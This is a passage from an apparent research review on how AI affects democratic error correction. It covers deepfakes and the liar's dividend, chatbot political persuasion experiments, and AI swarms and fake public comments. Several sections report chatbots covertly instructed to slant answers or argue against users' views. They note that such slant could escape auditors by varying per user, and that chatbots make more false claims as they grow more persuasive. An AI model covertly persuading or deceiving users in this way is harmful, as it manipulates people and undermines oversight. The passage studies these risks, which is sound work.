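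The counts also leave out what would have happened without AI. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Donald Trump repeatedly and falsely said in speeches, interviews and social media posts that people were bringing illegal immigrants into the country to vote. That October, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting, as PolitiFact noted in explaining why AI had not defined the election. Someone with a large following can spread a false belief without AI by repeating it, and a fabricated video may add little.

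To measure how fakes affect belief, researchers need to compare similar people who did and did not see one, much as the Brazilian audit lottery let researchers compare similar towns. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, did this in an experiment with 2,085 participants. The fakes falsely implicated a politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation and changed people's voting intentions, but text-only fakes did not.

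Dan also found that videos faked with traditional editing did as much harm as those faked with AI. AI does not seem to make any single video more persuasive, so its danger lies mainly in how many people can now make a damaging one. Fact checks by journalists reduced the damage, which suggests that a working press protects people against false reports as well as supplying true ones, though fact checks protect only the people who see them.

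People cannot be expected to protect themselves by looking closely. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, showed readers of a German newspaper three pairs of pictures and asked whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. Readers got 28 percent of the answers right on average, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. About 36 percent got every answer wrong, and only about 2 percent got all three right. The researchers chose the pictures to show how hard the task is, so people may do better with the average fake, but someone who wants to deceive the public can also choose the most convincing picture.

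Chatbots did little better in the Brennan Center's tests. When the researchers gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. California's AI Transparency Act now requires companies to put digital labels in the images their systems generate, which should make fakes much easier to identify. But *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most chatbots do not look for the labels. Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real may therefore make voters more confident without making them better informed.

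### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend". As an essay for the Brennan Center explains, they expected false denials to become more believable as the public learned about deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings of real people). Someone who knows that a computer can imitate any voice has a reason to believe a politician who says a recording is fake.

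Politicians used this defence before AI made such forgeries easy. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen "fake photos". The Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed a report by Amnesty International on the grounds that people can forge anything these days. The undercutting objection requires evidence that such denials work and that AI makes them more effective.

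*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), the first major test, reported five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read about it, and in two of the experiments others watched it on video. In most of the experiments, the politician then either did not respond or falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another accused the politician's opponents of a smear. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

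When the scandal was reported in writing, denials that stressed uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and denials that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who read about the scandal without a response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. This is a large effect for a single false statement, although participants had no journalist to rebut it, as they often would in real life. In a further experiment, the same researchers found that a fact check could eliminate the gain.

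The denials mostly failed against video. In the first experiment, in February 2021, neither claiming uncertainty nor blaming opponents raised support. In an exact repeat in November 2022, claiming uncertainty failed again, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues could not establish why the result changed. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22 to 8 percent, as Chesney and Citron's theory would require. But the repeat also took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and a different survey company supplied the participants.

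These results and Dan's experiment suggest that people gave video much more weight than text. That made them vulnerable to fake videos but also made it hard for politicians to deny real ones. If people learn to distrust video, fakes will mislead them less, but politicians will be able to deny real videos more easily. Since true evidence matters more than false evidence for correcting mistakes, a public that distrusts all video could be worse at holding politicians to account than one that is sometimes fooled.

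A newer experiment suggests that the protection may already be weaker. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed a German-language sample of 182 people a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

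Those who read the one-sentence false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, against about 3.0 for those who read the apology. On average, they also leaned towards thinking the genuine video had been manipulated, scoring about 4.7 on a scale where 4 meant undecided, against 3.7 for those who read the apology.

The leadership result is hard to interpret because the lie was compared with an apology, which confirms that the accusation is true. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that belief that the video was manipulated accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gain in leadership ratings. Much of the rest may reflect how little people think of a politician who admits to being drunk at work. Without a group who saw no response, the experiment cannot show how much better the lie worked than silence, the comparison Schiff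 and colleagues had made. The sample was also small, consisted mostly of students and watched foreign politicians they had little reason to know. The experiment is good evidence that video no longer convinces everyone, but weak evidence about the size of the effect in a real campaign.

The undercutting objection also depends on AI being responsible, and the evidence for that is thin. One of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with a simple denial of the kind politicians have always made. The claim of misinformation raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more than the denial did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may have rewarded the lie itself rather than its reference to fake news. Schiff and colleagues also raise the possibility that simple denials have become more effective in an age of misinformation, which their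 experiment could not test. They finished in November 2022, so they could not measure how people would react after years of cheap, realistic AI video.

### Why the dividend could still grow

Theory gives good reason to expect AI to make denials more believable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording a voter sees is fake even though it has passed some check for fakes, because that is how much room the evidence leaves for a denial.

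Suppose 1,000 political recordings are in circulation and 200 of them are fake. A detector that catches 80 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings will pass 40 fakes and 760 genuine recordings, so a recording that passes has a 5 percent chance of being fake (40/800). If 500 of the 1,000 are fake, the same detector passes 100 fakes and 475 genuine recordings, and the chance rises to about 17 percent. Any genuine recording therefore becomes easier to deny as fakes become more common, even if the detector stays equally accurate.

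Digital signatures, which cameras or publishers attach to recordings and forgers cannot copy, would remove doubt about signed recordings but make unsigned ones more suspicious. In the earlier case with 200 fakes, if 90 percent of the 800 genuine recordings carried a signature, the detector would pass 76 of the 80 that did not, along with 40 fakes. An unsigned recording that passed would then have a 34 percent chance of being fake. *Data Governance* describes this as a price on not signing. It may penalize the wrong people, since a frightened employee who secretly films misconduct may have an old phone or may not want the recording traced. Labelling laws have to take account of such cases.

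Voters do not know what share of recordings are fake. They may well overestimate it, which would help politicians disown genuine recordings. Internet users encounter misinformation less often than people commonly assume, according to research that *Echoes of Doubt* reviews, but public concern about it is high. The Gettysburg Connection, a local news site, reported an NPR, PBS and Marist poll in which 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misleading information in the 2026 midterms. More than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were not confident they could detect AI content, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026). Warnings about fakes are usually accurate, but they also make genuine recordings easier to disown.

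Sometimes people reject true evidence before any politician has denied it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, uses the term "perceived AI deepfake" for genuine material that people take to be AI-made. It attributes this reaction mainly to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept welcome information and look for faults in the rest. Someone who does not want to believe that their own side has committed an atrocity can now dismiss footage of it as AI-made without calling the witnesses liars.

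Courts can test a claim that a recording is fake better than voters can, because they can call witnesses and hear experts on where the file came from. But *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which examines evidence before the International Criminal Court, points out that such a claim can help a defendant even if it never persuades the judges. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order might say that someone cloned his voice, and prosecutors may then have to spend time and money proving the recording is genuine. If decisions about advanced AI come quickly, a year's delay could be nearly as useful to a guilty official or company as an acquittal.

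### Why scarce trust may raise demand for reliable reporting

Campante and colleagues tested whether people who learn how good fakes have become give up on the news. Working with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily, they randomly assigned 17,199 readers to one of two quizzes between 25 February and 9 March 2025. Half took a quiz on AI pictures, which was so hard that most did little better than guessing. The others saw similar photographs, all real, and identified the countries they came from, which they found easy. The researchers could then track the browsing and subscriptions of about 6,000 of the readers.

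The AI quiz raised readers' worry about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in every news source in the survey, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and overall trust fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. But they visited the newspaper's website 2.5 percent more often over the next three days. Campante and colleagues estimate that after five months, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions, which raised the share who remained by 1.1 percent.

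The researchers explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and choose the outlet with the least error. AI adds error to everything people read, but a careful newspaper can keep out some of the fakes by checking pictures before it prints them. Suppose a newspaper starts with an error of 1 and social media with an error of 2, and AI then adds 0.5 to the newspaper and 2 to social media. The newspaper's error rises to 1.5, so readers are right to trust it less. But social media's error rises to 4, so the newspaper's lead grows from 1 to 2.5. Demand for the newspaper can therefore rise even as trust in it falls, because demand depends on how much better it is than the alternatives.

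This is encouraging for error correction. Readers who respond this way reward outlets that check their facts, which gives newspapers a financial reason to verify more pictures. Campante and colleagues put the value of the extra subscriptions to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at €456,000 a year. The result also undermines the assumption that any fall in trust harms democracy, since people who trusted everything equally would have no reason to pay for good reporting.

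The effects were small, however, and some did not last. By the third week, the increase in visits was too small to distinguish from chance. A follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found that the quiz had no lasting effect on worry or trust. The increase in visits came from heavy readers, who already made more than 11 visits a day, while light readers did not change their habits. More than nine in ten participants were subscribers, and they rated their trust in the newspaper at about 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3.

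Many people have no newspaper they trust. In the American experiments by Schiff and colleagues, only 23 to 33 percent of participants who had read about a scandal but not a denial said they trusted the media. People who trust no outlet may respond to widespread fakes by ignoring the news, and the German experiment does not rule this out.

The model also depends on newspapers being able to keep out fakes. If AI adds as much error to a newspaper as to social media, the newspaper loses the growing advantage that would attract readers. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* has the staff to check a suspicious picture or telephone an unfamiliar contributor. The Iranian operatives sent the work of their invented journalists to small and medium-sized outlets, many of which may not have the staff for such checks. Readers who switched to a large national newspaper would get more reliable news, but that newspaper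 would be less likely to cover their own mayor.

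## How far can chatbots change a population's political views?

A fabricated video makes the same case to everyone who watches it. A chatbot can find out why a particular voter disagrees and answer that voter's objections, so many researchers have worried that it could be far more persuasive. But it can only persuade people who talk to it. The political scientist John Zaller drew this distinction in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which divides persuasion into two steps: a voter receives a message, and then accepts or rejects it. For a whole population,

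average change in views = share of people who receive the message × average change among those who receive it.

A chatbot that moves people by 20 points on a 100-point scale but reaches only one voter in a hundred changes the average by 0.2 points, less than the 0.5 points from a chatbot that moves people by a single point but reaches half of voters. Most experiments pay people to have the conversation, so they measure only how much it changes participants' views, not how many voters would have such a conversation unpaid.

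### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations took nine minutes on average and moved people about 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with a control group. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

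Personalization and greater computing power, two of the most common fears about AI persuasion, mattered less than expected. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user added only about 0.4 points, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added about 1.6. Later training made a bigger difference, as two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any AI company's help.

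The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human canvassers use did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This helps explain a later finding, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), that AI was more persuasive than a group of elite human persuaders that included four world champions of competitive debating. *The Levers* had predicted that this might happen because AI can produce so much information so quickly.

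In fact-checking, 81 percent of the chatbots' claims were rated accurate, but the share fell as the chatbots became more persuasive. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points on average, and would move those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation they studied.

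But inaccuracy itself does not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims appear to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. A chatbot could in principle be both accurate and persuasive, but an operator who cares only about persuasion has little reason to check the facts.

### Candidates, ballot measures and petitions

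People have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most policies. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk in 2024 with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). On a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), those who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked with the pro-Harris one. The share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump one.

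The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, but they are easy to overstate. Smithsonian Magazine reported that chatbots there shifted voters' ratings by ten points. That figure is the gap between people who talked with opposing chatbots, and each chatbot moved people about five points from where they started. The two sides' chatbots were almost equally persuasive, so if rival campaigns had equally good chatbots and equal audiences, much of the effect would cancel out. The danger is greatest when only one side can reach the audience.

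Much of the persuasive effect here also came from factual claims. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the gap fell from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and to 2 in Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-wing ones, even though all had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in the models' information. They also note that about a third of the American effect remained after a month.

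A smaller experiment in Massachusetts tested whether chatbots could change people's views on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants without an extreme opinion, those who talked with a chatbot in favour ended up 23 points more supportive than those who talked with one against. That gap is about eight times the one between the Harris and Trump chatbots. The sample was small, but the difference is consistent with people being easier to persuade on subjects they have seldom considered.

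Changing an opinion does not by itself put pressure on a government. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were correlated, so the many experiments on attitudes are a poor guide to what people will do. Signing a petition also takes less effort than attending a council meeting, so the result may not extend to more demanding kinds of pressure.

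### What it costs to start a conversation

A campaign that uses chatbots has to find people willing to talk to them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) first compared a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees available to state residents. Both immediately raised support by about 13 percentage points, and the effect had shrunk to about 5 points a month later. In a second experiment, a newer chatbot was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

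The researchers then spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting users to talk with a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including five cents for computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one vote, so a vote costs about $74. Offering users a dollar to take part lowered the cost per vote to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, lowered it to $48. Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, based on YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

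Chatbots look cheaper in that comparison, but the result depends on the researchers' assumption that a chatbot would be as persuasive in real life as in their survey, while an advertisement would keep only 1 percent of its effect. The 1 percent was the lowest guess from 12 experts on campaigns and survey experiments, and the median guess was 14 percent. The table shows the cost per persuaded voter if each method keeps 100 percent, 14 percent or 1 percent of its survey effect.

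| Method | Cost to reach one person | All of the effect | 14 percent | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 | $4,780 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | $377 | $5,280 |
| Chatbot, through Meta without payment | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $7,360 |

Advertisements are much cheaper in every column. Chatbots are cheaper only if their best case is compared with the worst case for advertisements. The researchers acknowledged they might have overstated the chatbots' real effect, partly because people on Prolific were more willing to engage than people on Meta.

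Chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advertisement on Meta wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would gain about 57,000 votes if it reached 130 million American adults at that rate, and about 5,500 votes from Prolific's entire American membership.

These obstacles apply to campaigns that have to recruit their audience. A company that already runs a popular chatbot does not need to pay anyone to use it, and could slip political arguments into conversations about other things.

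### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested that possibility in everyday use. They built a service much like ChatGPT and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The service ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and participants could import their preferences from the AI they already used. After four weeks, once participants were used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

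For the next eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

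The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The researchers chose the subject because few Americans have settled opinions on it and because it can come up easily in ordinary talk about jobs, money or automation. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the subject.

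After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story to the service's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had seen a mention, and the subject had come up in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. These figures overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

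The stealth campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (about half a point). To illustrate the difference, Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The stealth campaign shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

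The stealth result is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point figure is even less certain. Its plausible range runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. The experiment rules out an effect anywhere near as large as that of an open conversation, but it does not rule out one large enough to decide a close election. The researchers compare the size of the stealth effect to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate.

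Even though the chatbot was so restrained, users in the stealth group were more likely than the control group to say that it felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 each). These differences are small, and the stealth group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the service about as much. But a company that argued more forcefully would presumably annoy more people. Crude attempts are also easy to spot. When the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025, The New York Times reported on it within days.

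### Why the effect was ten times smaller

Many people never received the message, but this explains only part of the difference. The share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued for its assigned side was 51 percentage points higher with the hidden instruction. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who received the argument, so lack of exposure roughly halved the average effect. The people who received the argument still moved only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation.

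The models were persuasive when they discussed basic income openly. In a separate survey experiment, one such conversation moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The most likely reason for the weak acceptance is that a passing remark contains few facts and gives the user little to argue with. Stealth conversations had a median of 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones. This is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings about information.

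Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, or two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. But people who discussed money on the last day may differ from the rest. Repetition did not seem to increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more.

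Velez and colleagues point out that parts of their design made persuasion easier than usual. They studied a single policy on which few people have firm views and which both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported in some form. They expect smaller effects on a polarising issue or in a major election. A company could instead slant all its chatbot's answers slightly to the left or right, which would create more chances to persuade people but also leave more evidence for anyone checking.

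Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately gentle, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade, although *The Levers* found that such training can make models considerably more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand, far less than many people have used ChatGPT, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. The researchers also did not test biased search results, which might influence users without the chatbot having to argue. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that one hidden sentence in a chatbot's instructions cannot convert its users, but much weaker evidence that a determined company would fail after years of preparation.

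### How often people raise politics

Chatbots have their best chance to persuade when users bring up politics themselves, which seems to be rare. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms. Velez and colleagues report that 0.51 percent (about 1,275) concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent (about 25) asked for advice on how to vote. On the researchers' own service, about 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the midterms.

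A small share of conversations can still involve a sizeable share of people. If each user has 30 conversations a week and 0.51 percent of them concern an election, there is about one election conversation a week for every six or seven users. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and found that as many as 13 percent of eligible voters had used AI for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election.

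These figures allow a rough estimate for a whole electorate. If 13 percent of voters ask a chatbot about the election, and every chatbot raises the same candidate's vote among them by 2 percentage points, roughly as in the American experiment, the candidate gains 0.26 points overall (0.13 × 2). With an effect of 5 points, closer to the Canadian results, the gain is 0.65 points. Either gain could decide a very close election but would not change the result of most elections. The calculation also assumes that people who ask about politics are as easy to persuade as the participants in the experiments. They are probably harder to persuade, because people who follow politics closely tend to have firmer views.

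Voting advice is a narrow category, however. Anthropic found that about 5.75 percent of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, more than ten times the share about elections. Conversations about many government mistakes would fall into this broader group.

### Using chatbots to correct false beliefs

The same ability to answer objections one by one can help people abandon false beliefs. In a typical experiment, someone who believes a conspiracy theory talks with a chatbot that presents evidence against it. Velez and colleagues report that such conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations over nine trials. They take this figure from the AI Trials Observatory, a continuing review of randomised trials that Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg published in November 2026. The effect is larger than the one Velez and colleagues found for their own open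 conversation about basic income.

These trials have the same weakness as the experiments on political persuasion, because participants had to talk to the chatbot. Few people ask a chatbot to refute something they firmly believe. If chatbots can do only a tenth as much harm in ordinary use as surveys suggest, this benefit may also be smaller in ordinary use.

People who are merely unsure are more likely to ask. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge* also reports randomised trials with 2,858 people, in which talking with AI raised belief in true political information and lowered belief in false information as much as searching the internet did. So a chatbot that nobody has told to persuade seems to inform people about as well as the internet search many of them would otherwise use. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI improves on search.

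A government that has made a mistake might try to discredit chatbots that explain it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. Some first read a short message saying the AI was biased against their side, which made ChatGPT less persuasive. Such a warning protects people if the chatbot is biased but keeps them in error if it is not, much as falsely calling a genuine recording a forgery does.

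### Correcting a mistake is different from choosing a candidate

If a chatbot persuades someone to support Trump instead of Harris, or the reverse, the two sides won't agree on whether that person has made a mistake or corrected one. The experiments on candidates are therefore relevant to error correction mainly because the chatbots made false claims. The trials on conspiracy theories, misconceptions and political knowledge are more relevant, because they measure whether people accept evidence. The experiment on petitions is relevant to public pressure.

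People should also be easier to influence about a newly discovered mistake than about a presidential election. Most voters had known Trump for years, but the residents of a city with lead in its water would have no settled opinion about corrosion in pipes. They would be more like the Massachusetts voters considering psychedelic drugs, whose opinions shifted much more. They would also raise the subject themselves, which would remove the main obstacle to stealth persuasion. A chatbot had to wait weeks to mention basic income, but on the day the newspaper printed the doctor's results, thousands of worried parents might ask whether their water was safe.

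A preliminary test by Velez and colleagues comes closest to this situation. In July 2026, they paid users of their service to discuss social media with a chatbot. They secretly instructed the chatbot to emphasise social media's benefits for mental health to half of the users, and not to volunteer any harms. It gave the other half a balanced account. The secret instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the stealth campaign on basic income.

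One of the questions was whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. Participants' agreement that they do fell by 0.19 standard deviations in the slanted group, relative to the balanced one, and was still about 0.1 lower eight weeks later, although by the following week the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The parents in the city would want to know whether scientists think something is harmful. The researchers had not registered the test in advance, and participants had an incentive to discuss the subject, though a worried parent would not need one.

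Slanting a chatbot's answers this way would leave evidence, because the slant has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly put the same questions to chatbots and look for changes. Journalists could do this too, without access to the company's computers. But these checks work only if the questions cover the right subject and the chatbot answers the tester as it answers everyone else. The chatbot in the main experiment argued for basic income with some users and against it with others, depending on what each already believed, so an auditor with a new account might have seen nothing unusual.

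## Can governments and citizens still tell what the public thinks when AI can imitate citizens?

To correct a mistake, the people who can fix it also need information from citizens. In the city with lead in its water, the council learns from letters, public consultations, opinion polls and protests how worried residents are. Residents also learn from one another. A mother whose tap water turns brown cannot on her own make the council replace the pipes, so she may do nothing until she finds that hundreds of neighbours have the same complaint.

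AI can write to officials as citizens who don't exist. A company that profits from the cheap water treatment could send the council thousands of letters praising it, each apparently from a different resident. Once councillors know how easy this is, they also have an excuse to ignore genuine letters from parents, just as the liar's dividend gives people an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings.

### How one operator can look like a crowd

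Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved alike. An AI swarm would be harder to spot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-run accounts that each have a lasting identity and memory, write in their own style and adjust to how people respond. The accounts all work towards one operator's goal with little human supervision.

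According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is the illusion that "everyone is saying this". People treat agreement as evidence, which is reasonable when those who agree have made up their own minds. Suppose a father thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the water is safe, and that a resident is 1.5 times as likely to call it safe when it is as when it isn't. If ten residents independently call it safe, he should become about 98 percent confident (odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1). If one resident wrote all ten posts, he should be only 60 percent confident. If the water department's contractor wrote them and would have done so whether or not the water was safe, he should stay at 50 percent. If he can't tell these cases apart, he will be about 98 percent confident in all three.

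The article, published in the journal Science, is a forecast and an argument for new policies. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank posts and what they earn from fake activity. Their example of an earlier campaign is reassuring. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign relied on slow, expensive human workers and also aimed to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout would miss. Cheaper labour alone would not solve the campaign's other problem, which was that so few people saw its posts. A swarm would have to get into communities that the Russian accounts never reached.

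Schroeder and colleagues think AI agents could do this. But in October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, which examines influence operations in Mali and Ethiopia, still described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched". The Iranian operation with the invented journalists, which OpenAI reported that month, had some features of a swarm, but people still ran it.

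A swarm could also stop a mistake from being corrected without persuading anybody. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of AI accounts could harass a journalist, academic or whistleblower and make it look like a spontaneous public reaction. If the doctor who found the lead withdrew from public life after a month of abuse, the problem could go uncorrected even though most residents had believed her.

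### Fake comments and letters

People could fake public opinion on a large scale before modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

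A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC on net neutrality, or about 50 cents each, and half a million fake letters to Congress, WNKY's *NY AG* reported. The investigators attributed the fraud to marketing firms that the broadband companies had hired, and found no evidence that the companies knew of it. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) noted that fakes came from both sides of the dispute. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million by himself, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

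The fake comments may not have changed the outcome, because the FCC's chairman already favoured repeal. But they made the consultation useless as a measure of public opinion, and the attorney general did not publish her findings until more than three years after the repeal.

AI can make every letter in a mass campaign different, so officials can discount the letters less easily than a million copies of one letter. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether such letters would pass as genuine. Students wrote letters for and against positions on six issues, including gun control and health policy, and the researchers used them as examples for GPT-3, an early language model. As they explained in an article for Brookings, they then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. The legislators replied to GPT-3's letters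 only about two percentage points less often than to the students'.

A reply shows only that someone in the office thought the letter deserved an answer, not that the legislator changed a vote. An office may also treat five such letters differently from five thousand.

A case from Southern California shows how hard it is to establish what happened when thousands of public comments arrive. In June 2025 the region's air quality agency voted on rules that would impose fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Its board usually gets only a handful of comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 opposing this one, all through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

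The evidence in Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* is weaker than the headline suggests. Nobody outside the campaign knows how it used AI. The agency contacted a small number of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the message. Those denials are alarming, but five replies cannot show how many of the 20,000 messages were fake. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had approached more than half a million people, so a response from about 4 percent would account for all the messages. The board also had other reasons to vote no, including opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to sue.

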